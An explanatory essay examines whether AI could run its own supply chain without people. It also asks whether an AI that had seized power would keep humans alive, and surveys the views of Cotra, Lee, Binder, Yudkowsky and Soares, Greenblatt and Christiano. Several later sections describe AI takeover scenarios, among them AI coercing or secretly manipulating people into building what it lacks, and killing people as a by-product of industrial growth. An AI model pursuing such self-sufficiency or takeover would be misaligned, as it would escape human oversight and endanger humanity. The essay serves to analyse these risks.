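Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 95 per cent of its own weight. Each copy then needs 5 tonnes of parts from elsewhere, and ten doublings, which add 1,023 factories, need about 5,100 tonnes. If the deliveries stop, no new factory can be finished, and the existing ones run only until their bearings wear out and their chips fail. A factory that could make 99.9 per cent of its own weight would also stop eventually, though a stockpile of spare parts would last it longer.

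The last few per cent are also the most expensive. NASA's group calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get all the chemical elements it needed. In three different designs, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product provided over 90 per cent of the material. Getting the rest took far more:

| What the factory is made of | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram of product |
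|---|---|---|
| The group's own lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| The mix of minerals that Americans use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The materials of US industry as a whole | 84 | 2,984 kg |

A designer can make it much easier for machines to produce all their own parts by using fewer and more common materials. Machines on Earth wouldn't have to make every product in the present economy.

Chips are harder to simplify away. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer's observation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips, which puts chips at the top of everyone's list of vitamin parts, those a self-replicating system must get from outside. NASA's factory could have imported them from Earth. An AI population on an Earth without humans would have nowhere to import them from, and would need them more than any other part because it would run on them.

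Much smaller machines might avoid this problem. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips it produces at one time, and would take 24 days to produce its own weight in chips. For a proposed robot arm that would assemble molecules, the ratio is about 50 and the time about four seconds. This helps explain why Cotra thinks microscopic machines might arrive before robots can run today's factories. But the figures for the arm come from a design that hasn't been built.

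### Bodies or brains

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Lee's experience of writing about robots has made him cautious. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits are part of the reason. He drew a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

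He thinks replacing people would require humanoid robots, with arms, legs and hands, and that no prototype yet has all the abilities of a person. Once one did, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired copies.

Cotra replies that companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, and that the important question is why they aren't more useful. She leans towards thinking that their bodies are good enough and only the AI controlling them is weak, in which case better software could make millions of existing robots useful at once. If their bodies are inadequate, Lee is right that the countdown to robots replacing human workers hasn't started.

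Remote control provides a rough test of robot hardware, because a human operator does the thinking. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder concludes that hardware is not the bottleneck.

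That is good evidence that clumsy hands can do skilled work, but it doesn't show that they can do it quickly or cheaply. As Binder acknowledges, remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. This may be because the machines were slower than people, or because the owner still had to pay an operator.

Lee thinks matching the human hand is a serious obstacle for robots. They can dance fairly easily, he says, but have trouble picking up an object without crushing it, because this takes exactly the right amount of force. Collier mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so there is no good training data for touch. Others reply that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, just as self-driving cars use laser scanners because their cameras are worse than human eyes.

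Manufacturers are working on better robot hands. The Chinese company AgiLink has made over 15,000 and says its newest model can feel with its whole surface, according to *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (City News Service). Tesla's experience suggests that neither hardware nor AI is the whole problem. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk cited problems with the hands, the durability and the AI when he delayed the first customer deliveries of Tesla's Optimus robot.

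Hands may matter less than this suggests, because people designed today's workplaces for human fingers. Binder expects engineers to mount tools directly on robot arms. Lee also accepts that robots with poor hands could do most tasks, provided the robots were cheap and reliable, though the world's machines might need bigger knobs.

### A robot that lasts a week

Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week and then has to go back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself.

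If $N$ robots each last $T$ years, keeping their number constant takes $N/T$ new ones a year. For a workforce of 10 million robots, that means:

| How long a robot lasts | New robots needed per year | Time to reach that output, starting from 50,000 a year and doubling annually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 520 million | 13.3 years |
| 6 months | 20 million | 8.6 years |
| 1 year | 10 million | 7.6 years |
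| 5 years | 2 million | 5.3 years |

The starting figure of 50,000 is close to the world's output of humanoid robots in 2026. That many robots a year could sustain a permanent workforce of 250,000 if each lasted five years, but fewer than a thousand if each lasted a week. Lee similarly says that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could manage with robots that broke down every week.

The last column of the table slightly supports Cotra, because eight more years of steady doubling would make up for even a terrible robot. But 520 million robots a year is over five times the world's current output of motor vehicles, and no company would pay for such robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, so a robot that failed for good after one week would save only $5,040.

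Repair is usually cheaper than replacement, so it is more realistic to consider how much work repairs take. Suppose a robot works for a week, or 168 hours, between breakdowns. If mending it takes 17 hours of another robot's time, about a tenth of the robots' labour is spent on repairs. If mending it and making the spare parts take 168 hours of work, the robots have no time for anything else. If people have to do the repairs, the workforce depends on people however many robots it contains.

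The same reasoning gives a minimum lifetime for robots that build robots. If it took 2,000 hours of robot labour to make one robot, including the mining and all the parts, a robot would have to work around the clock for about twelve weeks to replace itself. Like the steel and robot firms, the robot workforce would shrink if robots wore out sooner.

### The robots of 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing very quickly. Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* quotes two estimates for 2025, about 16,000 from Counterpoint Research and about 13,000 from Omdia. Counterpoint counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, though a rival count in TechNode (2026) came to about 19,100. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September. TechNode cites forecasts of 60,000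 for the whole of 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s.

Ordinary businesses can already afford humanoid robots. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, sells a child-sized model for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one, according to Binder. Unitree made a profit of over 278 million yuan (about $41 million) in 2025.

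Most of these robots don't do the work a supply chain needs. Counterpoint found that over 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or producing training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses and logistics 5 per cent, a total of about 4,000 robots. TechNode's count puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent, but "commercial" may include robots that greet visitors. AgiBot, the market leader, expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks in China by the end of the year. Vedomosti reports that a project with robots in pharmacies has moved from a trial to everyday operation, while most industrial projects are still experiments.

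Shipments also don't show how long the robots last. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argues that the industry has shown it can build robots in large numbers, and that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough. Industry insiders make much the same point in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

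Tesla started making Optimus on a production line in October 2026, and Musk wants to build 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027. Reliability is a major hurdle there too, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). If each robot lasted only a week, like Lee's, that output would maintain a workforce of 20,000.

Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times as high as a year earlier, which by that standard is evidence against him. The evidence would be stronger if the buyers were mines and chip factories instead of amusement parks.

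### What the textbooks leave out

Even perfect robots would have to know what to do. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. He attributes this to how much the industry relies on *tacit knowledge*, which workers have but haven't written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

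Lee made a broader version of this argument in 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He wrote that much economically important knowledge is in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations, and that new knowledge comes from trial and error in the physical world. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Lee that a superintelligence might need fewer trials because it could choose designs that work even when some facts are uncertain, just as Lego bricks fit together without any measuring.

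Cotra has two answers. First, companies will train AI on the know-how of chip workers before anyone disappears, because automating their work is profitable. Second, AI systems may become good enough at learning in general to work out the rest. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experiment.

Lee questions how profitable it would be to automate the remaining work in fabs. He assumes that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines, so replacing them would save some salaries without making the fab run much faster. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, can easily supply, and Collier adds that attempts to build fabs in America keep running short of trained people. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects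 that the obstacle in America is a lack of the Taiwanese engineers' tacit knowledge. If so, the profit gives companies a strong reason to capture that knowledge without making it any easier to do.

Cotra's second answer is harder to judge, because learning by experiment takes time however clever the learner is. Suppose a batch of wafers takes three months to go through a fab. An AI that learned only from finished chips would get four rounds of results a year, so a problem that needed 40 rounds would take ten years. Testing many settings in each round and inspecting the wafers partway through might shorten this greatly. But if the AI had no notes to start from and its own chips lasted only six years, it might run out of working chips before it solved the problem. It could also go back to older, simpler chips if it had enough electricity to run them.

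Some of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about timing. In Lee's example, an industry loses its workers without having prepared, while Cotra's forecast is about an industry that has spent ten years trying to teach machines what its workers know. Both could be right, since the chip industry might need decades to recover if it lost its staff today but much less time if it lost them in 2036.

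### The last one per cent

Cotra thinks the number of people that AI depends on could fall from tens of millions to thousands, who would work alongside millions of robots. Lee disagrees because he expects the remaining tasks to be too scattered for so few people to reach.

The number of people needed for scattered tasks depends on how long each task can wait. Suppose the supply chain has 200,000 sites that occasionally need a human. Keeping one person at each site day and night would take about five workers per site, or a million in total. If each site needs help only one day a month and can wait for it, a travelling worker could look after 20 sites, and 10,000 workers would be enough. Lee's larger numbers are therefore more plausible for work like responding to power-plant alarms, which an operator has to do at once, than for replacing a worn conveyor belt.

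Growth in the industry raises the number of workers it needs again. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire a person for the rest and then expand production. If 50 million people support AI now and machines take over 99 per cent of their work, the industry needs half a million people. If it then grows to a hundred times its size, it needs 50 million again.

Binder uses the same arithmetic to reach a more optimistic conclusion about growth. If humans still have to do one task in 20, he argues, the people freed from the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. By then, he thinks, somebody will probably have automated the last tasks. Both arguments are sound within their scope, but the economy would still fail the removal test throughout the twentyfold expansion, because only humans could do the remaining task.

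Cotra wants to track the number partly because of what it implies for an AI that tried to seize power. An AI that needed a million people would need the cooperation of something like a large city, while one that needed a few hundred might get by with volunteers or people it had coerced.

### How fast a robot economy could double

Once machines could do all the work in their supply chain, their growth would no longer be limited by the number of people. Economists can estimate how fast they could then grow by applying von Neumann's method for finding an economy's maximum growth rate to real industries. Binder did this with the US government's tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He added the robots and chips that would replace the workers, and assumed no new technology and no superintelligence.

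| Case | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| Today's economy | A few decades |
| Automated, with nearly all output reinvested | About a year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under two years |
| Half the output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's production costs | Closer to two years than one |

Binder explains that today's economy grows so much more slowly mainly because there is no reason to build factories that nobody could staff. People consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. An automated economy could use its output to build new machines, including the ones that staff the factories.

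The start would be slower, since today's industry makes few robots and few of the tools for building them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. More people might work in factories during this boom.

Forethought also gives a figure of roughly one doubling a year, but it published an interview with Binder about this "industrial explosion", so its estimate isn't independent. The researcher Carl Shulman expects faster growth. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares the machine economy with living things, some of which can copy themselves in days. The interview describes a doubling every few months as possibly a conservative estimate. Living things show that such fast copying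 is physically possible, but nobody has built machines that do it, so Binder's figure rests on firmer evidence.

NASA's group assumed a pace similar to Binder's. In the *Feasibility* section of its study, the group supposes that a 100-ton lunar factory takes one working year to build a copy. If all the copies helped build each new one, output would reach about a million tons a year after ten working years. In its table, the group counts each working year as two calendar years, so this would take 20 calendar years.

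At any of these speeds, growth on Earth would soon run into limits. Shulman puts human energy use at about $10^{13}$ watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at $2 \times 10^{17}$ watts. Using 5 per cent of that sunlight would mean a thousand times today's consumption, or about ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year and two and a half years at one every three months. Beyond that, waste heat would start to make the planet uninhabitable for people, and Shulman expects industry to move into space.

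Minerals would matter less. Binder notes that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in mining costs would barely slow growth, though oil would run short.

Binder also finds that robots and chips costing ten times as much would hardly affect the growth rate. This addresses part of Lee's worry about durability, because a robot that lasts a tenth as long is roughly equivalent to one that costs ten times as much. If a normal robot lasted five years, the result would still hold for one that lasted six months, but not necessarily for one that lasted a week, about 1/260 of the normal lifespan.

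Binder's calculation does not address Lee's other objections. The tables show how much steel an industry buys, but not whether a robot can clear a jammed crusher or an AI can find the right settings for an etching machine. Binder assumes they can, since he defines AGI as an AI that can do the work humans do. He therefore estimates how fast a closed machine economy would grow, but not how soon one could exist.

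### What would settle the dispute

Cotra and Lee both want to track how many humanoid robots companies are making and how good the robots' hands are. Lee cares most about cost and ease of repair. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, because then the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall with experience. She also proposes a study of what people and robots each do at TSMC, in power production and along the rest of the supply chain.

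Cotra and Lee interpret specialised robots differently. Cotra counts any machine that takes over another task as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee thinks that arms bolted to a factory floor will keep needing a person to bring the parts, so if robotics advances quickly but few humanoids appear, he will conclude that people still have an essential role.

The following measurements would separate their forecasts:

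| Measurement | Result that would favour Cotra | Result that would favour Lee |
|---|---|---|
| People needed to sustain a fixed number of AI systems | Falls steadily towards thousands | Levels off in the millions |
| Working hours between repairs, and who does the repairs | Thousands of hours; other robots | A few hundred hours; people |
| Jobs that a skilled person can do by controlling the robot remotely | Nearly all, so only the AI is missing | Many remain impossible or far too slow |
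| New faults in a fab that AI resolves without an experienced engineer | Most of them, including rare ones | Only those in the records |

The first row is the most informative and the hardest to measure, because nobody can remove the people from a supply chain to see what happens. A company could partly test this by running one mine, power station or fab for a year with nobody allowed inside, recording every time someone had to go in and all the spare parts and repaired robots that arrived from outside. If those parts came from human workshops, a successful year would show only that the plant could run without its own staff.

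## Whether being useful would keep humans alive

A chip factory that could run for years without people might still run a little better with a few engineers. People could therefore stay useful to AI long after it stopped needing them. Some hopeful arguments, including Dekan's in *AI Needs Us?*, assume that being useful would be enough to keep them alive.

### The best available means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that an AI would keep people only if people were the best way for it to get something it wanted.

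Suppose a town's land and energy support people whose ideas are worth 10 to an AI, and the same land and energy could run computers that produce ideas worth 1,000. The townspeople are useful to the AI, but it would gain 990 by using the land and energy for computers instead.

The townspeople would still have a comparative advantage in something, as Smith's doctor did. But comparative advantage only helps a group divide work among its members, and Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that it assumes they will all continue to exist. He notes that when Europeans reached America, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. His point applies only to an AI strong enough to take the land, because a weaker one would have to buy it and the owners could refuse.

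*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of the supplement, tests the idea on an AI that cares about symmetry. Such an AI would have better options than keeping humans for their roughly symmetrical bodies or the many car wheels they make. It could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical, or build factories that made wheels faster. Even if some odd idea of symmetry led it to favour human bodies, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive than to keep everybody else. Yudkowsky and Soares think Musk's plan for an AI that values truth and curiosity fails for the same reason.

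This is convincing for goals that don't involve people. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that scenarios in which an AI builds a flourishing human civilisation are far outnumbered by those in which it does something else. That is true, but it doesn't show how likely each scenario is, because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. An AI that has learned from human writing may well end up with some goals about people, though people might not like them.

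Another suggestion is that people would always be useful because they see things differently from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could get more variety by designing many kinds of AI mind, and that these minds would use less energy than people do. Present-day models give this reply little support, since they tend to make the same mistakes. But nobody designed them to differ, and a superintelligence that wanted independent advice could try to design minds that do.

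### Horses after the tractor

Working horses are a well-documented case of useful animals being replaced. American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and under 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Meanwhile, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

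| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Average fall per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 3% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 6% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 10% |

The horses were still useful. About a third of farms worked horses or mules for at least one day in 1956, and a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco often couldn't afford a tractor. But two thirds of the farms that used the animals did so on fewer than 10 days that year, and the animals had to be fed every day.

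A horse can live for 25 years or more, so farmers could have caused the early decline of 3 per cent a year just by breeding fewer foals. Old age alone would not normally reduce a herd by 10 per cent a year. In 1940 the number of horses and mules slaughtered for animal food equalled 6 per cent of that year's fall in the population. By 1956 it equalled 49 per cent, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

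The number of horses later recovered. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* puts it at 6.65 million in 2023, although Csorba's figures count only horses on farms and this one includes horses kept elsewhere. People now keep horses mostly for sport, recreation and therapy, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024), which attributes this to "how horses tug at the human heart".

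This recovery fits Yudkowsky and Soares's condition. A tractor can replace a horse for ploughing but not for riding. Similarly, an AI that specifically wanted human company would find people hard to replace. Even so, owners decided which horses to breed. Registrations of thoroughbred foals rose from about 2,000 a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while donkeys and mules went out of use.

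Unlike horses, people can retrain for a different profession when they lose their jobs. They also own the land and the power stations, make the laws, and decide for themselves whether to have children. Horses had no say in whether anyone built tractors, but people are building the machines that might replace them. Humanity's position would become much like a horse's only after an AI took control. The history of farming is poor evidence about whether that will happen, but it is better evidence of how little being useful would protect people afterwards.

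### How many people an observer would need

Suppose an AI did find that people were the best thing to study. It might not need many of them. If it wanted to know what share of humans would behave in a certain way, it could observe a random sample of $n$ people. The usual margin of error, which covers 95 per cent of samples, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true share. The margin is widest when $p$ is one half:

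| People observed | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 percentage points |
| 1 million | 0.1 |
| 8 billion | 0.001 |

Increasing the sample from a thousand people to a million makes the estimate about 30 times as precise. Adding the rest of humanity improves it by at most another tenth of a percentage point. An AI comparing cultures would need a larger sample, but 1,000 people from each of 7,000 cultures would still be only 7 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the people alive today.

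But a small sample would miss most of the rare inventions and cultural shifts that Dekan emphasises. If one person in a million had a really new idea each year, a colony of 1,000 would wait about 1,000 years for one, while 8 billion people would have 8,000 a year. The colony would probably do even worse, because inventors depend on universities, suppliers and customers. Captives might also avoid trying anything their keepers could dislike, so the population would have to be free as well as large.

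This is a good reason to prefer billions of free people to a small colony, but keeping more people alive also takes more energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so a million people use 100 megawatts, as much as a large data centre, not counting cooking or heating. Their one new idea a year would have to be worth more to the AI than what it could discover by running another data centre of that size for a year. That might be true today, but it would be unlikely if the AI were far better than any person at nearly everything.

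People sometimes come up with the same idea independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, so doubling the number of people would less than double the number of different ideas. Even an AI that valued human inventions might decide that a few hundred million inventors were enough.

### On what terms

Being useful also wouldn't determine how an AI treated the people it kept. If it wanted to see how people naturally behave, it might leave them alone, as a careful naturalist does with a colony of penguins, and they could be as free as they are now. But it would have no reason to stop a famine, since it could also learn from how people cope with one.

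For other purposes, captivity would take fewer resources. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chickens, which are still the most efficient way to make eggs. Factory farms keep them in very unpleasant conditions because this produces the most eggs for the money. Farmers also bred them to lay faster and grow more meat, and some chickens now have breasts so heavy that they can't walk. An AI that needed people for one narrow purpose could breed them for it too, and their descendants might have little in common with anyone alive today.

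Some people do press farms to treat chickens better, but they do it because they care about chickens. Wanting cheap eggs would never lead them to do that. Being useful also protects hens only until somebody finds a better way to make eggs, and companies are already working on meat without animals.

An AI might also decide that it needed people's behaviour but not their bodies. It could scan their brains, run the copies as software and let the originals die. Whether the copies would be the same people is a hard philosophical question, but an AI that wanted only the data would not need to answer it.

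### While the machines still need people

Being needed would protect humans more than being useful. Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But she thinks they could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work. They could also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret.

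This protection also wouldn't cover everyone, because even tens of millions of workers would be a small part of humanity. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the AI might have to support a population several times as large, but that would still leave out most people.

In principle, irreplaceable workers can bargain by refusing to work. This would be difficult against an AI that needed any 10,000 of a million qualified people, because it could reward the first 10,000 who agreed. Some people might help willingly, for money or because they believed in the AI's aims.

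Ryan Greenblatt suggests in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that the years of dependence might even be especially dangerous. He expects that less powerful AI systems would be likely to kill a larger share of people in a takeover, because they would find it harder to win without doing so. But he also thinks that killing fewer people might help them keep human allies for a while.

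An AI with long-term plans would have a reason to stop depending on people as soon as it could. Cotra suggests that people could treat steps in that direction as a warning sign, since a present-day model that tried to seize power would have to start learning to look after itself. People would have a chance to stop it then, and might not get another once machines could manage without them.

### What it would cost to spare everyone

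People might survive without being useful if sparing them took almost none of an AI's resources. Greenblatt expects that, after a takeover, AI systems that didn't care about people would kill them mainly as a by-product of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans with waste heat. He thinks avoiding this would probably delay the systems' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that it would take well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

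The figure is so small because the AI systems would be planning for billions of years. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands. If each year of delay reduced what an AI could reach by one five-billionth, a month's delay would reduce it by one part in 60 billion.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wrote that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and that most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, treat fictional characters well or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's preferences were anywhere near as messy as people's, it might well spend a trillionth of its wealth on humans.

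Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight answers a simpler version of this argument, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap that let through about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune of 170 billion dollars is 77 dollars. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not give up that light just because it had plenty, as Arnault would not give a stranger 77 dollars just because he is rich.

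Humanity could not count on buying the sunlight either. Yudkowsky compares this to raising the 77 dollars by selling Arnault a biscuit. Arnault would have to want the biscuit enough to pay 77 dollars for it and be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere. Trade, too, would therefore work only if people were the AI's best available means of getting something it wanted.

Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. But he agrees that Arnault could spend 77 dollars on anything he wanted, so his argument doesn't rule out an AI that cares slightly about people. Christiano and Greenblatt don't claim that such an AI would spare people by accident. The two sides disagree about how likely an AI that had seized power would be to care about humans even a little.

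### Whether an AI would care slightly

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives one reason to expect AI to care slightly about humans. Most people wouldn't want to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took very few resources and carried no risk. AI might have the same attitude towards humans because it was trained on human writing, or because an attempt to give it good values partly succeeded.

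Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it care properly. In his reply to Christiano, he accepts that an AI might well care about something rather like humans. But he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he doesn't count as survival. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature but might change it to end the suffering of wild animals. He also argues that an indifferent AI would have a reason to act against people, because they might build a rival superintelligence. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could guard against that using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

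An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them out of caution. The *epistle to the successor*, an open letter to a future AI, points out that the AI will learn much more and may regret an irreversible decision. If sparing people took only a billionth of its resources, a one-in-a-million chance that living humans would later be worth a thousandth of its resources would be enough to offset that. The letter adds that bringing people back would probably take a lot of resources, and that they would trust the AI less afterwards. But storing DNA and brain scans might preserve most of the option of having humans later, using fewer resources than keeping people alive.

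### Deals with somebody else

Other powerful beings might pay an AI to spare humans. For example, the AI might expect to meet aliens, some of whom might care what had happened to the species that built it. They would be paying for human survival itself, so the AI could not offer a better substitute. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think people have this in mind when they ask whether AI would leave them alone.

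Christiano describes a stranger deal, offered by humans elsewhere in the universe who kept control of their AI. They could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believed that it had defeated humanity, and reward it if it treated the defeated humans kindly. An AI that really had won could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations, and a small chance of a reward might be worth more to it than the few resources that kindness would require. This works only if somebody runs the simulations and the AI takes the possibility seriously.

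People could also try to make a deal with AI systems before any takeover. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends training AI systems to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work and creating institutions through which people can make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI might prefer a modest but certain income to a gamble on controlling everything. However, such contracts would be hard to enforce once the AI was more powerful than the courts.

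### When slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that AI systems that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would fail. It could fail, for example, if the AI were impatient. If an AI cared only about the next ten years, a month's delay would deprive it of almost 1 per cent of everything it wanted, which is millions of times more than a billionth.

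Competition could have the same effect. If rival machine economies were doubling every three months, one that paused for a month would be about 21 per cent smaller than the others. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' delay can decide a war even if it hardly matters to the universe as a whole. An AI might also never get round to something it cared so little about, as people often don't.

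If AI systems take over against their developers' wishes, Greenblatt expects around half of the people alive at the time to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. The extinction estimate allows for deaths in the takeover itself and for AI systems that actively want to kill people. He calls the whole subject very speculative. One reader accepted most of his reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at 10 to 15 per cent at most, which would make death from industrial growth much more likely than survival.

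Even if an AI cared slightly about humans, it might not preserve the world they live in now. Keeping the Earth habitable would take more resources than keeping humans alive, and Greenblatt thinks that running them as software might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI willing to use only the resources needed for human survival might move everyone into a shelter and then boil the oceans.

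## What would have to hold for humanity to be a passing stage

People who survived in a shelter would still have lost the Earth to their machines. Since at least 1863, writers have expected machines to take humanity's place, but they disagree about what would happen to people and whether to welcome the change.

### Creating our own successors

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, who later became a novelist. He compared the development of machines with the evolution of animals and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

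Butler thought the machines would probably be kind, because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build new ones. He also considered what would happen if humanity died out, and wrote that the machines would be at least as badly off as an isolated Britain that had lost all its animals. But he acknowledged that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, and that people would help them get there because it was profitable. He didn't explain why the machines would stay kind once they could reproduce without people.

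Samuel Butler predicted this future without approving of it. His letter calls, perhaps not quite seriously, for people to destroy every machine. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a professor complains that many people seem ready to accept "so dishonourable a future".

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar prediction in *Mind Children* (1988) and looked forward to it. He expected a "postbiological" world in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he wrote that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. He didn't necessarily expect people to vanish at once, and his later book *Robot* suggests how they could live comfortably in a fully automated economy.

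The physicist Paul Davies reached the idea by thinking about aliens. Biological intelligence is "only a transitory phenomenon", he wrote in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *The Eerie Silence Quotes*, so any aliens we meet will almost certainly be post-biological. Because no one has encountered aliens, this is an extrapolation from what he expects to happen on Earth. In *Designed Intelligence* (2015), Davies described three possible futures, and humanity doesn't die out in any of them. People might refuse to enhance their brains and accept a subordinate place, enhance themselves and live alongside systems that are still superior, or merge with those systems.

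Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave a more explicit argument in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no single authority can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us, and he encouraged people to think of them as offspring they could be proud of.

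Whether machines will replace people is a separate question from whether that would be good. Robot sales and wage statistics are evidence only about the first. Still, approval can affect the outcome, because people who welcome a future may help to build it. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

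The last step of Sutton's argument is the least certain. Intelligence did help people gain power over stronger animals. But the cleverest people rarely run countries, because laws, property and armies strongly influence who does. Anyone arguing for succession has to explain what would happen to them.

### Five conditions

"Passing stage" can mean that people lose their leading position, that they gradually turn into something else, or that they die out while machines carry on. For machines to replace humanity in this last sense, five things would have to be true:

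1. *Learning.* The machines can learn what they need without new information from people.
2. *Goals.* They have goals of their own, or standing instructions that keep them ordering things from one another.
3. *Supplies.* They can produce everything they need, from electricity to spare parts.
4. *Control.* Human ownership, law and force no longer bind them.
5. *Indifference.* Neither the machines nor the institutions they run keep people for their own sake.

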